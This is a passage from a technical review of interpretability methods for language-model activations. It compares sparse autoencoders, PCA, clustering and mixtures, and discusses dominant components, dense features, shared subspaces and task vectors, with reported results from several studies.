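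| Model | Top 50 shared: standard | Top 50 shared: bypass | Top 50 shared: exclusion | Reduction in content error from bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% | 33.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 93.5% | 96.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 0.8% |

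For choosing features, exclusion works about as well as bypass and needs no retraining. Unlike bypass, it can't improve the reconstruction, but the improvement from bypass is large only in Qwen, where bypass also cut the harm from substituting the reconstruction for the real activation by 44%. Bypass stores one extra number per token, but in Qwen an SAE with 63 features plus PC1 kept over 99% of the improvement in content error. Removing more than one principal component seems unnecessary. In Pythia-160M, sharing among the top 50 rose from 4% to 86% after removing PC1, and stayed between 74% and 90% after removing two to fifty components.

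Whitening shrinks PC1 instead of removing it. Saraswatula and Klindt reported in 2025 that it improved classifiers based on a few SAE features, although it made reconstructions worse. Delisle and Tan tried a version that divides the scores on component i by √(λᵢ + ε), where λᵢ is that component's variance and ε is a ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen, it lowered the content error by 39%, compared with 38% for bypass with the same number of stored values. But the total error rose to 2.4 times its previous value because the SAE reconstructed PC1 less precisely.

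The results in Qwen are similar because whitening mostly shrinks PC1 a hundredfold relative to the other components, which is close to removing it. All the content together has only about a thousandth of PC1's variance, so at most around eleven other components can have a variance above ε. Whitening divides nearly all the rest by about the same number, √ε. Qwen is therefore a poor test of whether equalising the content directions is useful. Whitening reduced the content error by less than 2% in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and increased it slightly in Gemma-2-2B.

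### Where the repairs matter less

The most important features were reproducible without any repair in both Gemma models, where PC1 explains a smaller share of the variance. The same was true in the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explains only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top 50 features recurred. The problem therefore comes from a dominant direction, not from SAEs in general.

The results also depend on how a feature is removed. Setting it to zero breaks the cancellation completely. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with another positive value from the same feature, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred even without bypass. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% did, compared with 95.5% with bypass. In GPT-2, the damage is concentrated at the start of the text. Excluding the first position from the loss used for ranking raised sharing from 5.5% to 70% without changing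 the SAEs.

Reproducible features are not always more useful. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers for sentiment, news topics and emotions on the 20 most informative features, and bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. This makes sense because PC1 carries almost no information about those tasks, and because useful features are selected using the labels, regardless of their importance. With bypass, a language model's descriptions of the top features became better predictors of when those features fire in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models, but worse predictors in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

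The repairs helped more when researchers had to choose features by importance. In one test, Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. An edit counted as a success only if changing the subject of the sentence switched the verb and changing another noun did not. Edits based on the original rankings never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Excluding the features aligned with PC1 raised the success rate to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. With every ranking, the success rate was about 64% in Gemma-2-2B and zero in Pythia-160M.

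Many public SAEs avoid most of the problem because of how their data is prepared. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation. Their content error is 1.03 times the total error on the rescaled activations, but 10.9 times the total error on the original ones. Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, was trained without extremely long activations. Its content and total errors nearly match on ordinary tokens. On all tokens, the squared content error of its layer 7 SAEs is more than 170 times the content variance, which is far worse than guessing the mean. Dropping extremely long activations from the training data is safe only if the SAE never has to reconstruct them.

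### Features that fire all the time

SAEs also have *dense* features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Researchers have often suspected that these are training artefacts. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025). They removed the subspace of an SAE's dense features from the last-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B. A new SAE trained on what was left had almost no dense features. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect, so the dense features must come from something in the activations.

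Most features that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. We would expect this because an SAE's amounts can't be negative. Subtracting the mean leaves the toy background with the values −3 and 3, which an SAE can represent with one feature in each direction, each active on half of the tokens. The two features are best interpreted as opposite ends of one component.

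Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features by what they respond to or do. Some track how far a token is from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. In the last layer, some raise or lower the probability of many tokens with the same first letter. Others change how concentrated the next-token probabilities are but barely change which tokens are most likely. Some reconstruct the leading principal components.

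The least familiar kind takes its meaning from the context. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and used a language model to judge which end the continuation matched. The judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when it was given examples from the same text, and 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. This suggests that the direction is shared but what it represents depends on the text, although Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it might have a general meaning that is hard to describe. Someone who labelled it from its strongest examples across many texts could easily conclude that it was meaningless.

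These results are compatible with the evidence on tiles. Sun and colleagues show that the subspace behind the dense features is real, and Delisle and Tan show that the way a real direction is divided into features can be arbitrary. The two papers also study mostly different features. Tiles matter because their amounts are large, not because they fire often, and in Llama-3.1-8B they fire almost only on the marker at the start of the text. Sun and colleagues mainly used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs whose training data left that marker out. Gemma-2-2B is also one of the models in which important features recur anyway. Density alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a feature or to trust it.

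### Circles and groups of features

An SAE also arbitrarily divides any component that needs more than one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi found that the months form a ring in layer 8 of Mistral-7B, and that moving an activation around the ring changes which month names the model predicts. In an ordinary SAE for that layer, they counted 77 features that responded to month names.

The split can come from a limit on active features. Suppose an SAE may use only one feature for a point on a circle. Reconstructing every point to within 5% of the radius would take 63 directions, spaced evenly around the circle, and to within 1% about 315. If it may use two features at once, four directions are enough, because any point is a sum of positive amounts of two neighbouring ones. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature has d dimensions and at most k directions can be active, where k is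 less than d, the number of directions needed grows at least as fast as

(t ÷ ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the radius and ε the permitted error.

An L1 penalty encourages splitting even if enough features can be active. The penalty for the point (1, 1) is 2 with the two axes, but only 1.41 with a feature along the diagonal. Adding a direction in the plane always lowers the penalty for some points, so the penalty favours more directions. This follows from the same inequality that discouraged tiles. Penalising the amount of each feature used encourages features to point exactly along the activations they rebuild, which helps when the component is a line but splits a plane into many features. The proof does not apply to TopK.

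Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, activates directions in groups. In their main comparison on GPT-2, it has 4,096 groups of six directions and activates 20 groups per token. SASA doesn't penalize the amount of each direction within a group, but a different penalty encourages each group to use no more dimensions than necessary.

| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best of three ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
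| First letters fully absorbed | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Accuracy at telling members of a family apart (which weekday, which month) | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language-model performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy at predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The groups keep together information that an ordinary SAE splits up, but their reconstruction is worse. The loss in performance is small, but larger than the ordinary SAE's (1.3% compared with 0.3%). A group of related values is also harder to describe in words than a single feature.

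In Mistral, one group contained the whole ring of months. In prompts where a month was expected next, removing the group's subspace from the activation lowered the probability that the next word was a month from 86% to 41%. Removing the subspaces of comparison groups left it at about 85%. This is good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but it doesn't support interpreting the group's six directions separately, because rotating them and adjusting the encoder to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The loadings of a mixture of factor analysers can be rotated in the same way.

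### What the dictionary leaves out

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct also has structure. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) used linear regression to predict this error vector from the activation. The paper tested public SAEs for two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, and left out the first 200 tokens of each text, so massive activations at the first position can't explain the results. The regression explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Linear regression predicted the squared length of the error even better, typically explaining 70–95% of its variance.

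If a linear map can predict an SAE's error from the activation, this suggests that the SAE has missed whole directions. If an SAE for the toy data had only the background axis, its error would be (0, 2, 0) for task A and (0, 0, 2) for task B. A linear map that sets the activation's first coordinate to zero would predict this error perfectly. The SAE would have missed exactly the task-linked part, so a linear classifier trained on the error could identify the task every time.

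Larger dictionaries reduce this linear part of the error as they learn more features. But in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the remaining, nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues estimate that the unexplained variance would level off at 18.6% however large the dictionary became, and that about 12% would remain even after adding the linear prediction. Allowing more active features reduced the nonlinear part, so some of it may result from too low an L0 rather than from anything unusual in the activations.

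Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well, and its features were harder to interpret, which suggests that this part contains fewer ordinary features. The nonlinear part still affects the language model's output, since both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. Even if no SAE feature matches a task, the activations may contain a task-linked component, and a simple check is to test the error vector for it.

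## Telling shared components from task-linked ones

Searching an SAE's features or its error for a task-linked component requires a rule for recognising one. The rule should distinguish three properties, which are confused when large components are treated as background and small ones as specific. A component is *dominant* if it carries a large part of the variance, *shared* if it is present in all or most tasks, and *causally general* if removing it makes the model worse at all or most tasks.

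### Large, shared and needed

A dominant component isn't necessarily shared across tasks. Suppose activations along a direction have the same mean in ten equally common tasks but vary in only one, with a variance of 90. Their variance over the pooled data is then 9, the same as the toy background's.

Shared components are often small. *DECODESHARE* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 109 directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat that each accounted for at least 0.1% of the variance in all eight tasks it compared. Only one accounted for at least 1% in all eight.

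The model may not need a shared component. When Shao and colleagues removed three directions from a 32-dimensional shared subspace, accuracy went from 44.1% to 44.9%.

A component that the model depends on may carry no information about the task. PC1 in Llama-3.1-8B is an example, because its value at each position can be the same for every text.

A shared component can have different effects in different settings. Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*, added the same vector at the same strength to Qwen2.5-1.5B in two kinds of prompt. The vector helped the model choose the right answer in one kind and hindered it in the other.

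### Variance within tasks and between them

If a researcher knows which task each activation came from, the covariance matrix splits exactly into two parts. With equally many activations per task,

C = W + B

W, the within-task part, is the average of each task's covariance matrix around its own mean. B, the between-task part, is the covariance of the task means around the overall mean.

In the toy data, the task means are (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2). Each task's activations differ from their task mean by (−3, 0, 0) or (3, 0, 0), so W contains only the background's variance of 9. The task means differ from the overall mean by (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, 1), so B contains only the variance of 2 along the contrast between the two tasks.

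Neither part contains the overall mean, (10, 1, 1), which is what the two tasks have in common. Its last two coordinates might represent something like "this prompt sets a task", but two tasks aren't enough to tell. Adding a third group of ordinary text, (7, 0, 0) and (13, 0, 0), would give B a variance of 4/9 along the direction halfway between the two task axes.

Shared and task-linked components rarely separate this cleanly in real data. If task A's prompts were longer and had backgrounds of 9 and 15 instead of 7 and 13, the two means would differ along (1, 1, −1). Two means can differ along only one direction, so B would mix the background with the task. A task-linked component can also look shared. Suppose a fourth coordinate records sentiment, which is +1 or −1 equally often in task A and always 0 in task B. Its average is 0 in both tasks, so it adds nothing to B and adds a variance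 of 0.5 to W. Comparing the two tasks' covariance matrices would reveal the difference, because the variance of sentiment is 1 in task A and 0 in task B.

This split uses task labels, although only to group the prompts. Nobody has to specify what distinguishes the groups.

### Four ways to separate them

Subtracting the overall mean removes only what is constant, so it is better to subtract the activation for the same query without the task. If adding task A to a neutral prompt changes the activation from (7, 0, 0) to (7, 2, 0), the difference is (0, 2, 0). The background, here the 7, cancels whatever its value, unless the words that set the task also change it, for example by making the prompt longer.

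*Projecting out the top components of neutral text* removes the directions along which ordinary activations vary most. In the toy data, neutral text varies only along the first axis, so removing that axis leaves the task coordinates. But neutral text may also vary along directions a task uses, in which case the projection also removes part of the task.

*Contrastive PCA* compares two datasets, one with the structure of interest and one without. It finds the eigenvectors of

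C(target) − α C

with the largest eigenvalues, where α sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. If the target is the toy data and the background is neutral text, the first axis scores 9 − 9α and the contrast between tasks scores 2. The contrast comes first once α exceeds 7/9. With task A alone as the target, contrastive PCA would find nothing, since the task component would be constant.

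When one direction dominates the variance, this subtraction is sensitive to small differences in that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all the content together accounts for about 1/890 of the total variance. If PC1's variance were 1% higher in the target than in the background, that difference would be about nine times the content variance, so with α = 1 PC1 would be the first component. Raising α slightly or removing PC1 beforehand would avoid this.

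*Scoring each direction task by task* measures, separately for each task, how much activations vary along a common set of directions. A direction with high variance in every task is shared, and one with high variance in only some tasks is task-linked. Because this method compares variances, it can detect the sentiment coordinate above, but not a difference in means.

Shao and colleagues' steering experiments show that projecting out shared components can also weaken a steering vector's intended effect. For three classification tasks, a shared subspace estimated from neutral prompts held about 15–16% of each steering vector's squared length. Removing that part reduced the average intended effect from 0.038 to 0.031 on yes/no questions, but increased it from 0.010 to 0.015 on sentiment. Another vector made Llama write like a pirate. Projecting 16 to 64 leading components out of this vector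 made pirate words more frequent, but projecting out 128 removed much of the style, so some of those components carried part of it. The 128 components held only 30% of the vector's squared length.

### How DecodeShare finds a shared subspace

DecodeShare scores directions task by task, using activations from the stage when a model writes its answer. A model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, then generates one token at a time, reusing stored keys and values from earlier tokens. Shao and colleagues recorded activations at one layer during these single-token steps, with 128 prompts per task.

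They took equally many activations from each task and subtracted each task's own mean, which removes B. They then pooled the tasks, ran PCA, and kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat, that took 2,989 of the 4,096 dimensions. The score of component i in task t is

rₜᵢ = variance of task t along component i ÷ variance of task t along all the components kept

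A component is shared if its score is at least 0.1% in a chosen number of tasks. If a task's variance were spread evenly over 2,989 components, each would score 0.033%, so the threshold is about three times that. In the toy data, the background would score 100% in both tasks.

The size of the shared set depends heavily on the threshold. There are 109 shared directions at 0.1%, 2,353 at 0.01%, and one at 1%. The size also depends on how many tasks a direction must pass in. With 13 tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat had no directions that passed in all of them and 35 that passed in at least eight. Three other models had between 56 and 122 that passed in all 13. Shao and colleagues point out that falling just below the threshold in one task is enough to exclude a direction.

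Two tests checked whether the overlap between tasks was due to chance by comparing the number of shared directions with the number found in scrambled data. The first permuted the data within each task, and the second applied random orthogonal transformations and estimated the components again. At the 0.1% threshold, the real count in all four models was higher than the count from any of the 2,000 permutations or 200 transformations. At a lower threshold of 0.03%, with 13 tasks, two of the models failed the second test.

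Passing these tests shows that the tasks vary along common directions, but the reason could simply be that most of them are multiple-choice questions and share an answer format. In a late layer, the shared directions aligned more than other directions did with newlines, digits and the wording that introduces an answer.

### Removing the subspace

To test whether the model needs the shared subspace, Shao and colleagues removed it during generation and left the processing of the prompt alone. If the columns of Q are the shared directions, the edited activation is

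h − QQᵀh

Removing the 32-dimensional subspace from Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations lowered accuracy from 44.1% to 28.5%. The model's answer was taken to be whichever permitted answer it gave the highest probability, so badly formatted answers didn't count as errors.

Shared directions tend to have high variance, so removing them changes the activation more than removing random ones. Shao and colleagues therefore built two controls from directions outside the shared set, and matched the average squared length of the change to that from removing the shared directions. One control used a fixed number of directions and scaled up the amount it subtracted. The other removed more directions, and needed 1,843 to match full removal of the shared subspace.

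| Task | Unedited | Shared directions removed | Scaled-up control | 1,843 other directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 51.7% | 21.7% | 47.8% | 54.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 47.4% | 27.0% | 41.0% | 46.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 51.2% | 27.2% | 45.4% | 48.0% |
| StrategyQA | 55.5% | 54.9% | 49.2% | 51.5% |
| AQuA | 17.7% | 16.1% | 18.5% | 16.5% |

On the first three tasks, removing the shared directions brought accuracy close to guessing, which gives about 20% with five options and 25% with four. The controls did far less damage, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the drop. StrategyQA and AQuA provide little evidence, because the model was already near chance on them. Accuracy still fell when Shao and colleagues estimated the subspace without data from the task they tested, and when they changed the answer format. The average drop was 11.7 points with the original answer labels,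 10.9 with labels such as "Option A", and 7.8 when the model had to favour the full text of the right option.

This is good evidence of a causally general subspace, at least for question answering. Shao and colleagues also claim that one has to estimate the subspace from activations during generation. On seven tasks, removing 48 directions estimated that way lowered accuracy by an average of 19.5 points, while removing 48 directions estimated from the prompt's last token raised it by an average of 0.2. But another of their experiments, with 126 directions of each kind, contradicts the claim on most tasks.

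| Task | Unedited | Estimated during generation | Estimated from the prompt | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 55.6% | 23.8% | 20.4% | 54.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1% | 27.9% | 23.0% | 52.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 57.8% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 58.8% |
| QASC | 52.6% | 18.5% | 20.7% | 51.8% |
| BoolQ | 68.0% | 50.8% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 0.3% | 19.1% | 19.4% |

On the first four tasks, the directions from the prompt did about as much damage as those from generation. The source of the directions made a large difference only on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions, and on GSM8K, where the model writes out solutions to math problems. The number of directions doesn't explain the conflict, because with 16 of each kind the two sets again did similar damage on most of the multiple-choice tasks. The prompt pass therefore seems able to reveal directions that many tasks depend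 on, even if it misses some that matter for longer answers.

### A channel or a constant?

Shao and colleagues describe the shared subspace as a channel through which the model makes its decisions. This suggests its contents differ from question to question, but the ablation doesn't test that. DecodeShare subtracts the mean to find the directions, then removes the full projection onto them, including the constant part. In the toy data, it would select the first axis because the background varies by 3 on either side of 10, and the ablation would then delete the whole 7 or 13. The constant 10 accounts for 92% of the squared length removed. The ablation would therefore harm a model that relied only on a value near 10 as much as one that used the difference between 7 and 13.

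Restoring the shared component (*patch-back*) does not strengthen the evidence, because adding back exactly what the ablation removed undoes the ablation. Shao and colleagues took questions that the model answered correctly before the ablation and incorrectly after it, then put back the shared component recorded in the unedited run. When they did this at every step, the correct answer returned in 100% of cases, in all three models and at all three layers, as it was guaranteed to do. The 0% success rate for patching directions outside the subspace is no more informative, since the ablation never changed those directions.

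Patching in a component from elsewhere is a real test. On AQuA, for example, Shao and colleagues patched in the shared component from a different question that the model had answered correctly.

| Model and layer | From the same question | From a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, layer 4 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, layer 10 | 75.1% | 78.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, layer 24 | 57.6% | 36.4% |
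| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 4 | 100% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 10 | 100% | 96.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 24 | 100% | 24.6% |

At layers 4 and 10, a component from another question worked about as well as the right one, so the component can't have been supplying the specific answer. For tasks with open answers, a component from a different step of the same text also worked nearly as well. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shared signal changes little between steps. A simpler description is that much of it acts as a constant that later layers depend on, like the massive activations in Llama and GPT-2. At layer 24, the component seems to carry information about its question, because a component from another question worked much less well.

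A further test would replace the shared component with its average instead of removing it. If accuracy stayed near 44%, the constant part would be enough. If accuracy fell to around 28%, the variation would matter too. The 32-dimensional subspace does contain information that varies, because linear classifiers could use 29 of its directions to recognise digits and equation symbols, but that doesn't show that the model uses this information.

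### Task effects that ordinary components miss

DecodeShare starts with directions that explain variance in the pooled data, so it may not isolate effects that are small overall. Shu measured such effects by changing one fact at a time. In a typical prompt, Lina is red, Niko is blue, and the question is about one of them. Shu varied the two colours and the question independently, and recorded what the attention block added to the residual stream at a middle layer.

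The effect of a fact is the difference between the activations on two prompts that differ only in that fact. Shu compared how much of the squared length of these differences fell within 16 directions fitted to the task with how much fell within the top 16 principal components of activations on ordinary text.

| Model | Task directions | Ordinary principal components | Expected for random directions |
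|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 69.9% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.8% | 14.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.5% | 6.1% | 0.8% |

The last column is 16 divided by the number of dimensions. The task directions had an advantage because they came from the task itself, so the result for ordinary principal components is more useful. These components covered much more of the effect than random directions would but still missed at least 84% of it, so a researcher who kept only those 16 would lose most of what changes when a fact changes.

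Varying everything independently also makes it possible to separate what different questions share. If a and b are +1 or −1 depending on the two colours, and r is +1 or −1 depending on who the question is about, each activation can be written as a sum of eight vectors:

h = μ + aA + bB + rR + abI₁ + arI₂ + brI₃ + abrI₄

The vector I₁ represents whether the two colours match, and I₄ represents how that depends on the question. I₁ accounted for 94% of their combined squared length in GPT-2, 87% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. A single direction fitted to I₁ on some names covered 80–89% of I₁'s squared length on names not used in the fit. The middle layers therefore hold a relation between the two facts that stays much the same whichever person the question is about.

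Interventions suggest that the models use this direction. After removing it, Shu added back a version estimated from other names, which moved the outputs closer to their original values than a reversed or random vector of the same length did. But the direction's effect isn't fixed, since the same vector at the same strength pushed Qwen towards the right choice in one type of prompt and away from it in another.

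Shu explains this by the sensitivity of later layers. For a small edit, the change in an output is the dot product of the edit and the output's sensitivity. If that sensitivity were the same whatever the colours and the question, the edit would change every output equally and could not help the model choose between people. The edit affects the choice only through differences in sensitivity, and a different pattern of differences can reverse the effect. The label "helps to select the right person" would therefore be wrong for this direction, although "represents whether the colours match" might be right. The experiments used short artificial sentences and small models, so how common such reversals are in ordinary text is unclear.

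### When examples change the leading component

The background and the task-linked part can also change places as a prompt gets longer. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, studied prompts that set a task through worked examples, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. Llama 3.2-1B gave the right label for 4% of reviews without examples, because it could answer with any word, and for 87% with eight examples.

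Cho and colleagues ran PCA on the last token's activations across many reviews, separately for each number of examples. In later layers, PC1's share of the variance first fell as they added examples, then rose to as much as about 60%. The toy data can show why, with A and B now standing for the two labels. The background has a variance of 9 and the contrast between labels has a variance of 2, so PC1 is the background, with 82% of the total. If examples reduce the background's variance to 2, PC1's share falls to 50%. If they reduce it to 1, the contrast between labels becomes PC1, with 67%. This fits Cho and colleagues' interpretation that examples first suppress variation irrelevant to the task, and the task information then lines up with PC1.

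PC1 may therefore be a different component in a prompt with eight examples than in a prompt with none, and removing it as background would be a mistake when the prompt has eight. Unlike the examples, an instruction that asked for the sentiment and named the two labels barely changed how the variance was distributed, though it raised accuracy to 49%. The geometry associated with a task thus depends on how the prompt specifies the task.

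Cho and colleagues then looked for attention heads that increase the share of task-related variance. They measured this share with a small filter trained on labelled reviews, so this part was supervised. Across six classification datasets, disabling those heads in Llama 3.2-1B reduced average accuracy from 71% to 55%, while disabling the same number of random heads reduced it to 67%. When the correct label was missing from the examples, accuracy fell from 15% to 1% with those heads disabled and to 11% with random heads disabled. The heads clearly matter, but disabling them may have effects other than stopping the removal of irrelevant variation.

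This account does not cover every task. Cho and colleagues tried to improve a model's answers to prompts without examples by filtering the last token's activation down to a few dimensions. This worked for sentiment and for matching people to professions, where many inputs have the same answer. It failed for matching countries to capitals, whatever the size of the filter. Each country needs a different answer, so most of the information about the country is relevant. A task-linked component can be small when the task has two labels, but there is no reason to expect a small one when the task has hundreds of possible answers.

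### Task vectors and what they contain

A *task vector* summarises what a task adds to an activation. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, calculate it by taking the last token's activation for a query with an instruction or examples, subtracting the activation for the query alone, and averaging the difference over 256 queries. Adding the task vector to the activation for a query alone can make the model perform the task.

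They then split the vector using the labels. In a language model, each possible next token has an output vector, and the token's score is that vector's dot product with the final activation. If the output vectors for "positive" and "negative" are u₁ and u₂, the two directions are

task recognition: u₁ + u₂

task learning: u₁ − u₂

The recognition direction favours both labels over all other words, while the learning direction favours one label over the other. They resemble the sum and difference of the task axes in the toy data, where the sum was absorbed into the mean and the difference formed the contrast. The rest of the task vector is a residual.

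Horiba and colleagues found that adding only the recognition part changed the labels' scores relative to other words but hardly changed them relative to each other. Adding the learning part changed the labels' scores relative to each other, and sometimes relative to other words too. These effects follow partly from the definition, since a vector made from the labels' output vectors will affect the labels' scores if it reaches the output intact. They are less obvious when the vector is added in earlier layers, because later blocks could transform it.

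Adjusting the sizes of the two parts improved the task vectors. With vectors from instructions, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on unseen film reviews rose from 11% to 80%. With vectors from examples, it rose only from 80% to 83%. Much of the gain may come from making the model answer with a label at all. A fixed learning part pushes every query towards the same label, so it can correct a bias between the labels, but the information about which label is right for each review must come from the query's own activation. Horiba and colleagues found that accuracy was often high with a small learning part, which fits this explanation.

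The split is useful but not unique. Adjusting the vector along random directions sometimes helped too, especially for vectors built from examples, but less reliably. Horiba and colleagues also caution that their two parts may not capture everything involved in recognising and learning a task.

Sparse dictionaries can split task vectors without using labels to choose the directions. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding for In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found that a sum of a few SAE features approximates task vectors well in Gemma 1 2B. Some of these features can make the model perform the task without any examples. Other features fire earlier in the prompt, where the task has just been completed in an example.

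An SAE can still miss a small task-linked component next to a larger one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested SAEs on sentences in which GPT-2 Small has to work out who receives something. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is Mary. The SAEs found interpretable features, but these gave less control over the model's answer than a supervised dictionary built from known properties of each sentence, such as the names and their order. The SAEs also tended to miss a property that affected the answer if another property was even slightly larger. They call this *occlusion*, and it means the background doesn't have to be hundreds of times larger than the task-linked component to hide it.

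### Separating what persists from what is new

Position in the text offers a clue without task labels, because the task usually stays the same throughout a prompt while the current word changes at every token. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) use this to split each activation into a part predictable from earlier activations and a part that is new. They argue that ordinary SAEs handle this difference in timing poorly because these models treat successive tokens as independent. Their method separated slow-changing from fast-changing information and detected boundaries between events in a text.

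The predictable part is a good place to look for a task, but it also contains any persistent background. If every token of a toy prompt had the activation (7, 2, 0), with 7 from the background and 2 from the task, both would be predictable from context. Comparing the predictable parts of many prompts would help, because whatever they all share cancels out. A background that differs between prompts, such as 7 in one and 13 in another, would remain, and separating it from the task would still require comparing tasks. The split could also miss a task that changes partway through a prompt, because the change counts as new at the first token of the new task.

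## How the methods compare on the same activations

PCA, clustering, mixtures and SAEs put the shared background in different places, so a task-linked part looks different in each of them.

| | PCA | K-means | Mixture of factor analysers | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A component is | A direction at right angles to the others | A cluster centre | A region, with a centre and a few local directions | A learned direction that is active on few tokens |
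| The shared background goes | Into the mean and the leading components | Into every centre, and sometimes into the choice of clusters | Into the centres, the local offsets or both | Into the offset, a few dedicated features, or many features at once |
| A task-linked part looks like | A contrast between tasks, often in a minor component | One or more clusters | Membership of a region, or a position within it | One or more features that fire mainly in that task |
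| The user must choose | The scaling and the number of components | The scaling, the distance measure and the number of clusters | The number of regions and of local directions | The dictionary size, the sparsity rule and the number of active features |
| Typical failure | Mixing features that overlap or have similar variances | Splitting one task by its background, or cutting up a continuum | Local axes that have no fixed meaning | Absorbing the background into specific features, or changing with the seed |

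The best method depends on the component's purpose, such as rebuilding activations, steering the model towards a concept or locating the information that decides an answer.

### Rebuilding the content

Delisle and Tan compared SAEs with two versions of PCA, each using 64 numbers per token. Fixed PCA uses the same 64 components for every token, PC2 to PC65. Per-token PCA picks the 64 components with the largest squared scores on each token. The table gives the content FVU on 100,000 activations from the training data, so the SAE values differ slightly from those on held-out text.

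| Model | Fixed PCA | Per-token PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 |

The SAE had the lowest error in all nine models tested, even though it had to use some of its 64 features for PC1 and the PCA versions did not. Part of its advantage comes from choosing different components for different tokens. When PCA could also do this, the gap in error shrank by 45% in GPT-2 and 44% in Qwen, but by only 31% in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama.

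The rest of the gap comes from the SAE's directions, which are learned for this purpose and four times as numerous as PCA's. Delisle and Tan's experiments with dictionary size in GPT-2 give a rough idea of how much the extra directions matter. The content FVU was 0.131 with 6,144 features, 0.149 with 3,072 and 0.176 with 1,536. They didn't train an SAE with 768 features, the number of components PCA has. If halving the dictionary again raised the error by another 20–25%, it would reach about 0.21 or 0.22, compared with 0.362 for per-token PCA. On that estimate, the larger dictionary accounts for about a third of the remaining gap, and the learned directions for the rest.

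Using 64 numbers per token isn't quite an equal budget either, because one also has to record which 64 components are active, which fixed PCA doesn't require. This takes about 310 bits per token with 768 components and about 440 with 3,072.

Shafran and colleagues compared public SAEs with mixtures and k-means on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. The table gives the mean squared errors, which can be compared only within a row.

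| Model and layer | SAE | Mixture, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

In Shafran and colleagues' figures, the mixture has a lower error than the SAE in two of the four layers, although they write that the SAEs had lower errors in every setting. At layer 8 of Llama, even k-means with 1,000 centres had an error of only 0.007, less than a third of the SAE's. They don't explain this result, but massive activations could be responsible, because a single centre can represent a group of very long, nearly identical vectors, while an SAE that gets their length slightly wrong has a large squared error. These errors include PC1, so they don't show which method represents the content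 best.

### Detecting and steering concepts

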